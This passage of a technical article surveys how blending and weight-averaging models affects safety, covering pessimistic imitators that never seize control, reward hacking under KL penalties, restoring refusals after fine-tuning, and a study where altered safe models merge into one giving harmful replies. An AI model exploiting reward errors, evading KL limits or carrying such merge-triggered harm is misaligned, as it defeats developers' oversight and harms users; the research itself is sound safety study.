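| Pessimistic, using all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

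An ordinary Bayesian imitator would assign a small positive probability to seizing control, which an agent could then amplify. The pessimistic imitator assigns zero probability to seizing control in both cases, and considering the third hypothesis only makes the imitator ask for help.

The guarantee holds because the pessimistic imitator never gives any action a higher probability than the person would, provided the true description of the person is in the set. Lowering the reference's probabilities can only increase an agent's KL divergence from it. An agent within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within b nats of the person, even though KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. If α is less than δ times the true description's starting weight, that description stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

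Requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated an assistant learning how a travel agent chooses restaurants for three demanding clients. The assistant considered about half a million hypotheses and asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, although most steps required no decision. No client left in any of 20 runs. Their general theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, so requests must eventually become rare. But for this example, with equal starting weights, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be much use in predicting when that will happen.

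Nobody yet knows how to build a pessimistic imitator at the scale of a language model. A developer would have to choose α without knowing the starting weight of the true description, and the theory assumes that one of the hypotheses describes the person exactly. The obvious approximation is to train several models and use the lowest probability any of them assigns. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a failure could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

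The remedy also limits what an agent can achieve. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that it works only until someone wants an AI to do something people can't. A cure for malaria might require steps nobody would think of, even though anyone could recognise the result. Another commenter replied that rewards are also hard to extend to unfamiliar situations.

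Even a perfect model of the person wouldn't guarantee useful behaviour. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty can fail if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls too slowly as its size grows. An agent can then earn a very high average reward by slightly raising the probability of a few wildly overrated answers. Its KL divergence from the reference stays small, but it is no more useful than the reference. The reward models they measured appeared to have lighter tails, which avoid this problem.

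Other researchers have built the pessimism into the reward. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), combining several reward models pessimistically reduced reward hacking, where an agent exploits errors in the reward, in earlier tests. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a single reward model to be cautious about unfamiliar answers, and agents trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one.

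Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent whose model of the world allows for a large negative reward, −L, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. If L is 1,000, a 1% risk of that loss outweighs anything the agent could gain, so the agent avoids untested plans once it has learned to expect good rewards. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that it never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. This agent is also a theoretical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

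### What applies to blending?

Consensus sampling involves no reward, so its guarantee applies directly to choosing outputs from several models. Whether the theorem about imitators applies to a blend depends on how developers trained the strong model.

If the strong model was trained from the reference with a reward and a KL penalty, blending the two is approximately the same as changing the strength of the penalty. The blend then behaves like the agent in the theorem, even though nothing optimises a reward during decoding. If the strong model was merely trained on more text, blending doesn't search for the harmful policy that the theorem proves exists within the KL budget. It also doesn't favour policies that stay close to the reference until an unusual event occurs and use the budget then.

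The lack of a triangle inequality matters in both cases because the reference is still an imperfect imitator. It also matters that continuing a behaviour once it has started adds little divergence from the reference. Suppose the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0.999 in the strong model and one in a million in the reference, but the reference then continues the answer with a probability of 0.9 per token. An equal geometric mixture of the two models starts the harmful answer about 3% of the time and then continues it with a probability of 99% per token, so nearly all the protection comes from the first token.

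With a budget of 1 nat for that token, anchored decoding would start the answer about 10% of the time, and carrying forward 14 unused nats would remove the limit. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider total KL divergence instead of KL divergence per token. At 1 nat per token, anchored decoding allows 256 nats over 256 tokens, which is nearly 13 times the budget with which the Mixtral teacher learned to say nothing.

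## What changes when weights are averaged with an earlier checkpoint?

Averaging a model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint produces a single model to run for each answer, while anchored decoding and consensus sampling run at least two. The developer chooses only the mixing weight w. Trying a new value takes minutes and no training, so developers usually build several blends, test each on examples kept out of training, and use the best.

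The effect of averaging depends on which checkpoint has the good behaviour. If fine-tuning has reduced a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, averaging its weights with those of the original chat model restores much of that tendency. If the earlier checkpoint never learned to refuse, the averaged model refuses less often than the later one.

### Recovering lost accuracy in image models

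Wortsman and colleagues developed the method for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a lemon". Fine-tuning it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, makes it better at ImageNet but often worse at recognising the same objects in sketches, in paintings or from odd angles. Researchers call this kind of change in the test data a distribution shift.

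WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning) fine-tunes the model as usual and then averages its weights with those of the original. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows accuracy on one of the five shifted test sets, which consists of photographs that an older model misclassified.

| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (w = 0) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
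| Average (w = 0.5) | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Fine-tuned (w = 1) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 |

The averaged model scores higher than both of the models it combines in every column. WiSE-FT scored 4 to 6 points higher than earlier fine-tuning methods on the shifted sets. The equal average gained 1.7 to 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model on six other kinds of shift, including new regions in satellite images and new locations for wildlife cameras. It lost at most 0.3 points on the data used for fine-tuning. Even without any shift, the best w raised accuracy on seven standard datasets by 0.8 to 3.3 points.

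Wortsman and colleagues recommend w = 0.5 when nothing else is known about the task, since it came close to the best value in most of their experiments. Tuning on ordinary held-out data can miss large differences in performance on shifted data. Two learning rates gave ImageNet scores only 0.3 points apart, but scores on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who wants to recover a lost ability therefore needs held-out examples of both that ability and the new task.

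### Trading reward against KL

The same step can limit how far reinforcement learning moves a language model. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) trained Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with a reward learned from human preferences. They treat KL divergence from the starting model as a sign of how much the model has forgotten. Each round of their procedure has three steps.

1. Train two or more copies of the model separately. The KL penalty keeps each copy close to a running average of its own past weights, instead of to the fixed starting model.
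2. Merge the copies by spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc instead of a straight line. A straight average of two very different weight changes is shorter than either, so it falls back towards the starting model.
3. Average the merged model with the starting model.

The next round starts from the average at w = 0.3.

In the third step, lowering w reduced KL proportionally more than it reduced reward. This is plausible because KL divergence is at its minimum of zero at the starting model, so for small changes it grows with the square of the distance, while reward grows roughly in proportion to distance. At w = 0.3, the model would keep about 30% of the gain in reward but only about 9% of the KL. Large changes won't follow this arithmetic exactly.

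At a given KL, the averaged models also earned more reward than the checkpoints saved during training. Training for longer and then averaging with a small w was better than stopping early, even for a developer who wanted to stay close to the starting model.

These rewards come from the same reward model that guided the training, and Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes unreliable far from the starting model. The whole procedure also did well on independent tests. After three rounds, the trained model solved 66.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 55.6% for Google's own release of the model, but that comparison doesn't isolate the averaging step. Further rounds brought no further improvement when evaluators compared the model's answers with those of rival models.

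### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Developers often adapt a chat model to a task such as answering medical questions. Even if the new training data is harmless, the adapted model may start to comply with requests it used to refuse. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) averaged each adapted model with the chat model it came from. They tried nine values of w from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one that scored best on held-out examples of the task.

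The researchers measured safety by giving the models harmful instructions from AdvBench and HEx-PHI and having a separate classifier judge the replies. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which gave harmful answers to 0% of AdvBench instructions and 1.2% of HEx-PHI instructions before fine-tuning.

| Task | Task score, tuned | Task score, averaged | AdvBench harmful %, tuned | AdvBench harmful %, averaged | HEx-PHI harmful %, tuned | HEx-PHI harmful %, averaged |
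|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 67.8% | 69.2% | 4.3 | 0.6 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Medical advice | 0.571 | 0.574 | 30.1 | 0.3 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Programming | 74.2% | 75.3% | 2.3 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Using software tools | 0.899 | 0.927 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

Averaging removed most of the added harm without lowering any task score. The medical score measures only how closely an answer resembles a doctor's, so it can't show whether the advice is good. Averaging also restored most of the model's lost ability to follow detailed instructions.

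The other two models had lost less safety. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, fine-tuning on reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 9.1% to 17.9%, and averaging lowered it to 12.3%. Training on software tools slightly reduced the rate, to 8.1%, and averaging raised it to 9.4%. The rule about direction predicts this small rise, since the original model gave harmful answers more often than the fine-tuned one.

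Choosing w by task score alone is risky, so a developer who wants to restore safety should also measure it when choosing w. Farn and colleagues also tried spherical interpolation on the medical Llama model, again choosing w by task score. The selected blend had a slightly better task score than the straight average, 0.579, but gave harmful answers to 24.3% of HEx-PHI, six times the straight average's rate. Spherical and straight interpolation usually give similar results for models this closely related, so the difference probably arose because selecting by task score led to a blend nearer the fine-tuned model.

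A specialist model may also have no safe ancestor. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) starts from a medical model and a general chat model, both made separately from the base version of Llama 3 8B. Its method, MergeAlign, takes the weight change that produced each one and adds both changes to the base at full strength:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+(\theta_{\text{medical}}-\theta_{\text{base}})+(\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

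This is the same as averaging the medical and chat models and then moving twice as far from the base, so it corresponds to w = 2 with the average as the strong model. The table compares MergeAlign with spherical interpolation between the medical and chat models. The safety columns show the percentage of safe replies to two prompt sets, BeaverTails and a collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers.

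| Model | Medical tests | BeaverTails | Provocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 61.4 | 67.8 | 29.7 |
| General chat | 58.1 | 99.3 | 98.8 |
| Interpolated | 62.2 | 95.5 | 92.3 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.7 | 98.3 |

The medical model listed methods when asked how to make a walkway slippery, while the merged model warned that someone could fall. Results for a finance model were similar. Its share of safe replies on BeaverTails rose from 79.7% to 99.7% after merging, and its finance score fell only from 74.5 to 74.1.

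Interpolation did nearly as well, but only when the mixture varied across layers. The middle layers came mainly from the medical model, and the first and last layers came mainly from the chat model. When every layer had the same mixture, with 70% of the weight on the medical model, only 79.4% of replies to the provocations were safe.

MergeAlign made a Qwen programming model safer with little loss of skill, but it made a Qwen mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics. The paper suggests that mathematical reasoning is more sensitive to changes in the weights.

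*SafeMERGE* (2025) also treats layers differently, merging only selected layers of the fine-tuned model with a separate model trained on a small amount of safety data. A developer has to train the safe model only once and can then reuse it for many tasks. In tests on four language models, the method gave a better balance of safety and task performance than the other defences tried.

### Restoring calibration at the expense of safety

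When a chat model is averaged with its raw base, the earlier checkpoint is the one without safety training. But the base is well calibrated, and chat training damages that calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. Expected calibration error measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so 0 is perfect.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested weight averaging on Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. On a set of very hard science questions, chat training raised the Gemma models' average confidence from about 40% to more than 90%, with little change in accuracy. Averaging the chat models' weights with those of the base models reversed part of this increase in confidence.

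The table shows how w affects the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Accuracy and calibration error are measured on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. ToxiGen is a test about hateful statements, and a higher score means the model is safer.

| Mixing weight | Gemma accuracy | Gemma calibration error | Gemma ToxiGen | Qwen accuracy | Qwen calibration error | Qwen ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
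| w = 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.02 | 43.2 | 43.6 | 0.06 | 60.3 |
| w = 0.1 | 43.2 | 0.08 | 43.2 | 44.0 | 0.07 | 59.3 |
| w = 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.17 | 43.2 | 44.9 | 0.11 | 58.0 |
| w = 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 43.3 | 45.5 | 0.15 | 58.5 |
| w = 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 54.6 | 45.8 | 0.19 | 58.3 |
| w = 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 0.28 | 58.1 |
| w = 1 (chat) | 39.8 | 0.53 | 86.4 | 43.1 | 0.45 | 82.8 |

At w = 0.5, the blend's calibration error was half the chat model's for Gemma and a third of it for Qwen, and both blends were more accurate than either parent. Bigger models gained more. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma models, the best blend scored more than 4 points above the chat model, but only 2 to 2.5 points above the base. Hu and colleagues used spherical interpolation here, but a straight average of the Gemma weights gave almost the same results.

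Averaging reduces safety much faster than it restores calibration. Moving Gemma's weights a tenth of the way back to its base model recovers about 20% of the lost calibration but loses 65% of the chat model's ToxiGen advantage. For Qwen, the same move removes the entire advantage. No value of w in the table keeps most of the safety while improving calibration.

Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model and no blend is less safe than the base. Their figures don't quite support the second claim, since every Qwen blend scores slightly below the Qwen base on ToxiGen. They also tested for hazardous knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Gemma's blends answered up to 58.8% of these questions correctly, versus 56.2% for the base and 56.4% for the chat model. This is probably the same accuracy gain that appears on MMLU-Pro,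 applied to dangerous subjects.

The comparison with the base also matters less to a company choosing what to release, because it would be replacing a chat model and the blend follows instructions better than the base does. Hu and colleagues still advise thorough safety testing before anyone uses a blend.

Gemma's ToxiGen score stays at 43.2 from w = 0 to w = 0.3, which is one reason to be cautious about the exact numbers. A model that gave the same answer to every question would also get a constant score, so the test may be a poor measure of safety in that range. But the sharp drop just below w = 1 appears in both models.

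Averaging can also make a model worse at following instructions. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey requirements such as a minimum length, Gemma's score fell from 77.1% to 76.2% at w = 0.9 and to 47.5% at w = 0.5. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost far more at w = 0.9, where its score fell from 73.0% to 39.2%. The same blend kept its accuracy on a set of hard reasoning tasks and cut its calibration error there from 0.20 to 0.07, so a developer who tested only those tasks would miss the loss in instruction following.

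### Subtracting a toxic weight change

If a developer can make a model with more of the fault, the useful direction is away from it. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic online comments. They called the resulting weight change a task vector and subtracted a multiple λ of it from the original model:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{original}}-\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{toxic}}-\theta_{\text{original}})$$

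This is extrapolation with w = 1 + λ, where the toxic model is the reference and the original is the strong model. It is the weight version of steering with only an anti-expert.

The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a toxic model's logits doubled perplexity in the *DExperts* experiments, but that result isn't directly comparable because it measures how well a different model predicts the generated text, rather than how well the edited model predicts existing text. Subtracting weights requires the toxic copy only once, whereas subtracting logits requires running it at every token.

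### Extrapolating beyond an aligned model

A developer can also push a finished chat model away from the version saved just before preference training, the stage that favours answers people like. ExPO, which Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, introduced, moves the weights further in the direction of that training:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}})$$

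Here w = 1 + α. The argument is that preference training usually stops short of the best point, partly because of the KL penalty. If people's approval was still rising when training stopped, a small step further in the same direction should raise it more.

Zheng and colleagues tried values of w from 1.1 to 1.5 on twelve openly available models and used a separate reward model to choose among them. All twelve models improved on both main tests. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 to compare each answer with GPT-4's own, and corrects the win rate for GPT-4's preference for long answers. The corrected win rate rose by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. The 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 gained the most, rising from 21.2% to 25.7%. On a conversation test marked out of 10, the gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.66.

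Extrapolation also partly made up for a shortage of training data. Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different fractions of the same preference dataset.

| Data used | Win rate, trained | Win rate, extrapolated | Corrected win rate, trained | Corrected win rate, extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 17.9 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 22.7 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
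| 40% | 12.1 | 17.7 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 14.7 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 20.2 |

The extrapolated model trained on 20% of the data beat the one trained on all of it. The gain at 40% was much smaller, so undertraining alone doesn't explain the benefit. Zheng and colleagues think the direction of the weight change was better at 20%, but a developer couldn't have known this in advance from the training run.

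They also warn that extrapolation strengthens whatever else the model picked up from preference training, such as a habit of writing long answers. Extrapolating the weights can therefore amplify the effects of a flawed reward. Their results show signs of this. The win rate of the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 rose by 10.1 points, but by only 2.4 after correcting for length.

### Where extrapolation breaks down

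Hu and colleagues found no benefit from extrapolation at all. They moved Gemma 3 12B beyond its chat version, away from the raw base.

| Mixing weight | MMLU-Pro | IFEval | Competition mathematics | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1 | 39.8 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 0.53 |
| w = 1.1 | 38.4 | 75.4 | 55.1 | 0.55 |
| w = 1.2 | 36.7 | 71.4 | 52.8 | 0.57 |
| w = 1.5 | 29.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 0.61 |
| w = 1.8 | 17.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 0.67 |
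| w = 2 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

The decline starts immediately and becomes severe by w = 1.5, still within the range Zheng and colleagues used. By w = 2, the model does little better on MMLU-Pro than guessing among ten options.

The two results are compatible, because w measures distance relative to the gap between the two models. ExPO's reference is the model just before preference training, and a KL penalty usually keeps the trained model close to it. Hu and colleagues' reference is the raw base model, so the gap includes all the training that turned it into Gemma's chat model, and moving half that distance is probably a much larger step. That gap also combines the effects of several kinds of training. In the *OPDArena* experiments, moving beyond the trained model helped after reinforcement learning but not after training to imitate fixed solutions, and a chat model has usually had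 both. A developer with access to the intermediate checkpoints could extrapolate from the last stage alone, but many companies publish only the base and the finished model.

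## Why does averaging weights remove some behaviours and not others?

Averaging two models' weights tends to weaken a behaviour that only one of them has and keep one that both have. For models whose weights are close together, this follows because averaging their weights is nearly the same as averaging their logits. For models further apart, the result also depends on whether they produce the behaviour in the same way internally.

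### When averaging weights averages logits

Let Δ be the strong model's weights minus the reference's, and let f be the logit that a model gives to some token. Expanding f around the reference gives

$$f(\theta_w)\approx f_{\text{ref}}+w\,g+\frac{w^2}{2}\,q$$

Here g is the slope of the logit in the direction of Δ, and q is its curvature in that direction. Setting w = 1 gives the strong model's logit, f_ref + g + q/2. The output blend's logit is therefore f_ref + wg + wq/2, and the two kinds of blend differ by

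$$f(\theta_w)-\big[(1-w)f_{\text{ref}}+w f_{\text{strong}}\big]\approx-\frac{w(1-w)}{2}\,q$$

If q is small, the weight average behaves like the geometric mixture. Halving the distance between the models halves g but divides q by four, so the match improves as the models get closer. Extrapolation makes the match worse. The difference is q/8 at w = 0.5 but q at w = 2, which may partly explain why Hu and colleagues' Gemma model broke down so quickly beyond w = 1.

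A toy network shows the effect of curvature. Suppose a signal reaches a token's logit through one internal unit with input weight a and output weight b, so that it adds a × b to the logit. The table compares averaging two models' logits with averaging their weights.

| Case | Model 1 | Model 2 | Logits averaged | Weights averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference (a = b = 2.2 and a = b = 2) | 4.84 | 4 | 4.42 | 4.41 |
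| Only one model has the behaviour | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Both have it, in the same unit | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Both have it, in different units | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

When only one model has the behaviour, averaging weights halves both a and b, so it weakens the behaviour more than averaging logits does. In the last row, both models have the behaviour, but averaging their weights halves it because each model relies on weights that the other doesn't use.

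Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, compared the two kinds of blend by their loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Leaving out a calibration factor, their approximation is

$$L_{\text{weights}}-L_{\text{outputs}}\approx\frac{w(1-w)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2L_{\text{weights}}}{dw^2}+\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}\big[f_{\text{strong}}-f_{\text{ref}}\big]\right)$$

The first term favours averaging weights if the loss is convex along the line between the models. The second term always favours averaging outputs. It measures how unevenly the two models' logits differ across the possible answers, and is small if the models are similar or the averaged model is confident. If logits changed exactly in proportion to the weights, the two terms would cancel.

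The formula agreed well with tests on fine-tuned CLIP image models, except those trained with a high learning rate, which moves the weights a long way. Wortsman and colleagues also compared averaging weights with averaging outputs, using 72 fine-tuned models. Averaging all their weights gave 80.0% accuracy on ImageNet and 51.5% on the shifted test sets, while averaging outputs gave 81.2% and 50.8%. The best single model scored 80.4% and 47.8%. Averaging outputs improved calibration, but averaging weights did not. Hu and colleagues did improve calibration by averaging weights, but one of their two models was already well calibrated.

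### Why a shared start matters

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss does not rise anywhere along the straight line between their weights. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested when this happens. For each of several image classifiers, they trained two copies from the same random starting weights, with the data in different orders, and measured the error at 30 points along the line between them. For all but the smallest classifier, the network halfway along the line did no better than random guessing, although both trained copies worked well.

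They then split the copies later in training. For ResNet-20, a small network, the barrier disappeared when the copies shared only the first 3% of training. For the larger ResNet-50, they had to share the first 20%. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, but the result was the same when every copy got a full-length training run after the split.

Fine-tuned versions of one model share far more training than that. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that such models stay close together and in the same low-loss region. A network's internal units are interchangeable, so models trained separately can learn the same skill in different units, as in the last row of the toy table. Reordering one model's units to match the other's can remove much of the barrier. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter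 Pretrained Transformers* (2026) applied this reordering, along with related adjustments, to separately trained language models of up to about a billion parameters.

A behaviour can disappear halfway along the line between the two models even if the loss stays low, because the loss is an average over many examples and the behaviour may affect only a few of them.

### Shared skills survive and unshared ones fade

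In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) proposed that averaging preserves knowledge the models share and tends to erase the rest. They fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a different shortcut in each copy's training data. In one copy's data, a review containing a certain made-up token was always labelled positive, even if it called the film "excruciatingly unfunny". In another's, the label depended on the order of two such tokens. They trained each copy until it followed its shortcut on more than 95% of test examples.

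An equal average of two model copies that had learned different shortcuts remained accurate on ordinary reviews but relied less on both shortcuts. Averaging six copies reduced accuracy on the shortcut tests to about chance, and the average did slightly better on ordinary reviews than the individual copies. A single model trained on all the data together still learned most of the shortcuts.

The most direct test averaged two copies of a model. Both copies had one shortcut in common, and each also had one of its own. The averaged model kept the common shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, and mostly lost the other two. Whether a behaviour survives averaging therefore depends on whether both models have it, not on whether it is useful.

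These tests can make a gradual weakening look like complete forgetting. Suppose a shortcut adds 6 to the logit of the wrong label, while the words of the review add 4 to the logit of the right one. The model picks the wrong label. If a second model also adds 4 for the words of the review but lacks the shortcut, averaging the two models' logits gives 3 for the wrong label and 4 for the right one. The prediction is now correct, even though the shortcut still has half its strength. A shortcut that started at 10 would still produce the wrong label after averaging, by 5 to 4, so a strong enough shortcut can survive even if only one model has it.

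### Diluted memories

The memorisation experiment measured strength more directly. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, each on 3,000 passages from news articles, 1,000 of which were the same for all four. Their memorisation score is roughly a model's perplexity on a set of passages divided by the original GPT-2's, so a lower score means more memorisation. The last column shows the same ratio for new articles, calculated from the perplexities they report.

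| Model | Passages only copy A saw | Passages every copy saw | New articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copy A | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.50 |
| Average of two copies | 0.49 | 0.23 | 1.35 |
| Average of three copies | 0.66 | 0.24 | 1.30 |
| Average of four copies | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.28 |
| One model trained on all the passages | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.10 |

The shared passages stay almost fully memorised. Passages that only copy A was trained on become harder to predict with each added copy, but they remain much easier to predict than new articles. On a logarithmic scale, the averages of two, three and four copies keep about 53%, 35% and 27% of copy A's advantage on these passages. Averaging logits would keep roughly a half, a third and a quarter. Averaging weights seems to dilute the memories in proportion to the number of copies, rather than erase them.

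Zaman and colleagues suggest protecting personal information by splitting a dataset, training a model on each part and averaging the models' weights. A private detail that appears in only one part would then be harder to extract, but someone might still be able to tell whether it was in the training data. The averaged models also predicted new articles worse than the single model trained on the whole dataset.

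Training on combined data reduced social bias about as well as averaging did. Zaman and colleagues trained one classifier on tweets whose labels were linked to the author's gender, and another on tweets whose labels were linked to the author's age. Averaging the two reduced a measure of age bias from 0.185 to 0.063 and of gender bias from 0.122 to 0.047, with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on the combined data gave 0.099 and 0.033, with higher accuracy. Each dataset was balanced for the other trait, so combining them weakened both links. By contrast, combining the film reviews did not weaken the planted shortcuts, because each special token still predicted the label perfectly.

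### Do shared skills use the same weights?

To explain these results, Zaman and colleagues measured how much each weight matters for a skill. Their measure, Fisher information, is the average squared change in the log-probability of an answer when that weight changes slightly. After scaling each model's values F to add up to 1, they calculated the overlap between two models:

$$\text{overlap}=\sum_i\sqrt{F_{1,i}\,F_{2,i}}$$

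The overlap is 1 if the same weights matter equally in both models, and 0 if the models use entirely different weights. In two pairs of models, it was 0.81 and 0.77 for ordinary review-reading, and 0.69 and 0.68 for the models' different shortcuts.

The difference is in the expected direction but not large. An overlap of nearly 0.7 suggests that even unrelated shortcuts rely on many of the same weights. The test covered only two pairs of models, and all the experiments used BERT or GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards.

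The pattern applies to averaging weights, not to adding weight changes. If two fine-tuned models both learned a skill, adding both models' weight changes to the original model at full strength counts that skill twice. *When Shared Knowledge Hurts* (2026) identifies this over-counting as a reason merged models can do badly even when their tasks don't conflict.

### When both models have the fault

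If averaging preserves whatever both models have, it can't remove a fault that a fine-tuned model kept from its earlier checkpoint. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily faults survive fine-tuning. It calls two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance unaffected. A classifier that recognises aeroplanes by their shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on blue sky, because changing the background affects only the second.

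Their main claim is that if no straight low-loss path connects two models, even after their units are reordered, the models must use different mechanisms. They show this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones. But models with different mechanisms can sometimes be connected too. In Zaman and colleagues' film-review experiments, for example, accuracy on ordinary reviews held up all along the line between models with different shortcuts.

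In the main experiments, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten categories. The position of the box indicated the category, and networks learned to rely on it. There was no straight low-loss path between a network trained with boxes and one trained without them, though a curved path was easy to find.

They then used clean photographs to fine-tune the networks that relied on the box. At small and medium learning rates, a network usually stayed linearly connected to its starting point and continued to use the box. At a large learning rate, it lost that connection and stopped using the box, but a rate that large may also destroy much of what the network had usefully learned.

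The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean photographs. 80% of the original training images had boxes. The last column shows accuracy when the box stays in place but the photograph is swapped for another, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Photograph swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
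| Ordinary, small learning rate | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Connectivity-based | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |

The three networks look equally good on clean photographs, and only the other columns show that ordinary fine-tuning left the habit in place. Averaging such a network with its starting checkpoint would combine two models that both rely on the box. Wortsman and colleagues used averaging to recover accuracy that CLIP had lost, but fine-tuning had caused that loss, whereas the habit here was already in the starting checkpoint.

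The last row is Lubana and colleagues' remedy, connectivity-based fine-tuning. It trains the network on clean photographs with two additional goals. The first is to create a barrier between the new and original weights by raising the loss on images with boxes, measured at random points along the line between the two sets of weights. The second is to give each category the same internal representation with and without boxes. The barrier forces the network's mechanism to change, and matching the representations steers it towards a mechanism that ignores the box.

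The remedy worked less well on a harder set with 100 categories. When 90% of the original images had boxes, the network still scored 46.0% with the photograph swapped. The remedy also requires examples with and without the cue, so a developer has to know what the fault is. A developer who knows this can instead train a copy that has more of the fault and subtract that copy's weight change, as Ilharco and colleagues did for toxic text.

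### Can safe models merge into an unsafe one?

Two models can pass the same safety test for different reasons. If both refuse harmful requests but use different units to do so, the toy table suggests that averaging their weights may weaken the refusals. Zaman and colleagues saw something similar with two models that could both pass one shortcut test, each by a different rule. Scores on the shortcut tests dropped partway along the line between the two models' weights.

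The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviour that none of their parents had. In the clearest demonstration, *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately altered pairs of models so that each still refused most harmful requests, but the merged model gave harmful replies to between 72% and 85% of such requests. The alterations had some visible effect before merging, raising one Llama 2 model's rate of harmful replies from 3% to 26%. Merging the unaltered models gave rates between 2% and 24%, similar to those of their parents.

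That comparison suggests that ordinary merging of safe models doesn't usually produce an unsafe one by accident. Other evidence often cited for the danger is less direct. *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Hammoud and colleagues as showing that safe models can merge into a misaligned one, but the conclusion it quotes from that work, "one bad model spoils the bunch", is about a merger in which one parent was already misaligned.

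Merging in a harmless skill can reduce safety if the original model's safety training was weak. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) added the weight change from mathematics training to three chat models and counted harmful replies to a fixed set of 400 requests. Llama and Qwen, which initially gave harmful replies to 17% and 20% of the requests, became no less safe. Mistral started at 48% and got worse at every strength they tried. Adding a single weight change at full strength recreates the mathematics model, so Mistral's decline was probably caused by fine-tuning rather than by a conflict between two safe models.

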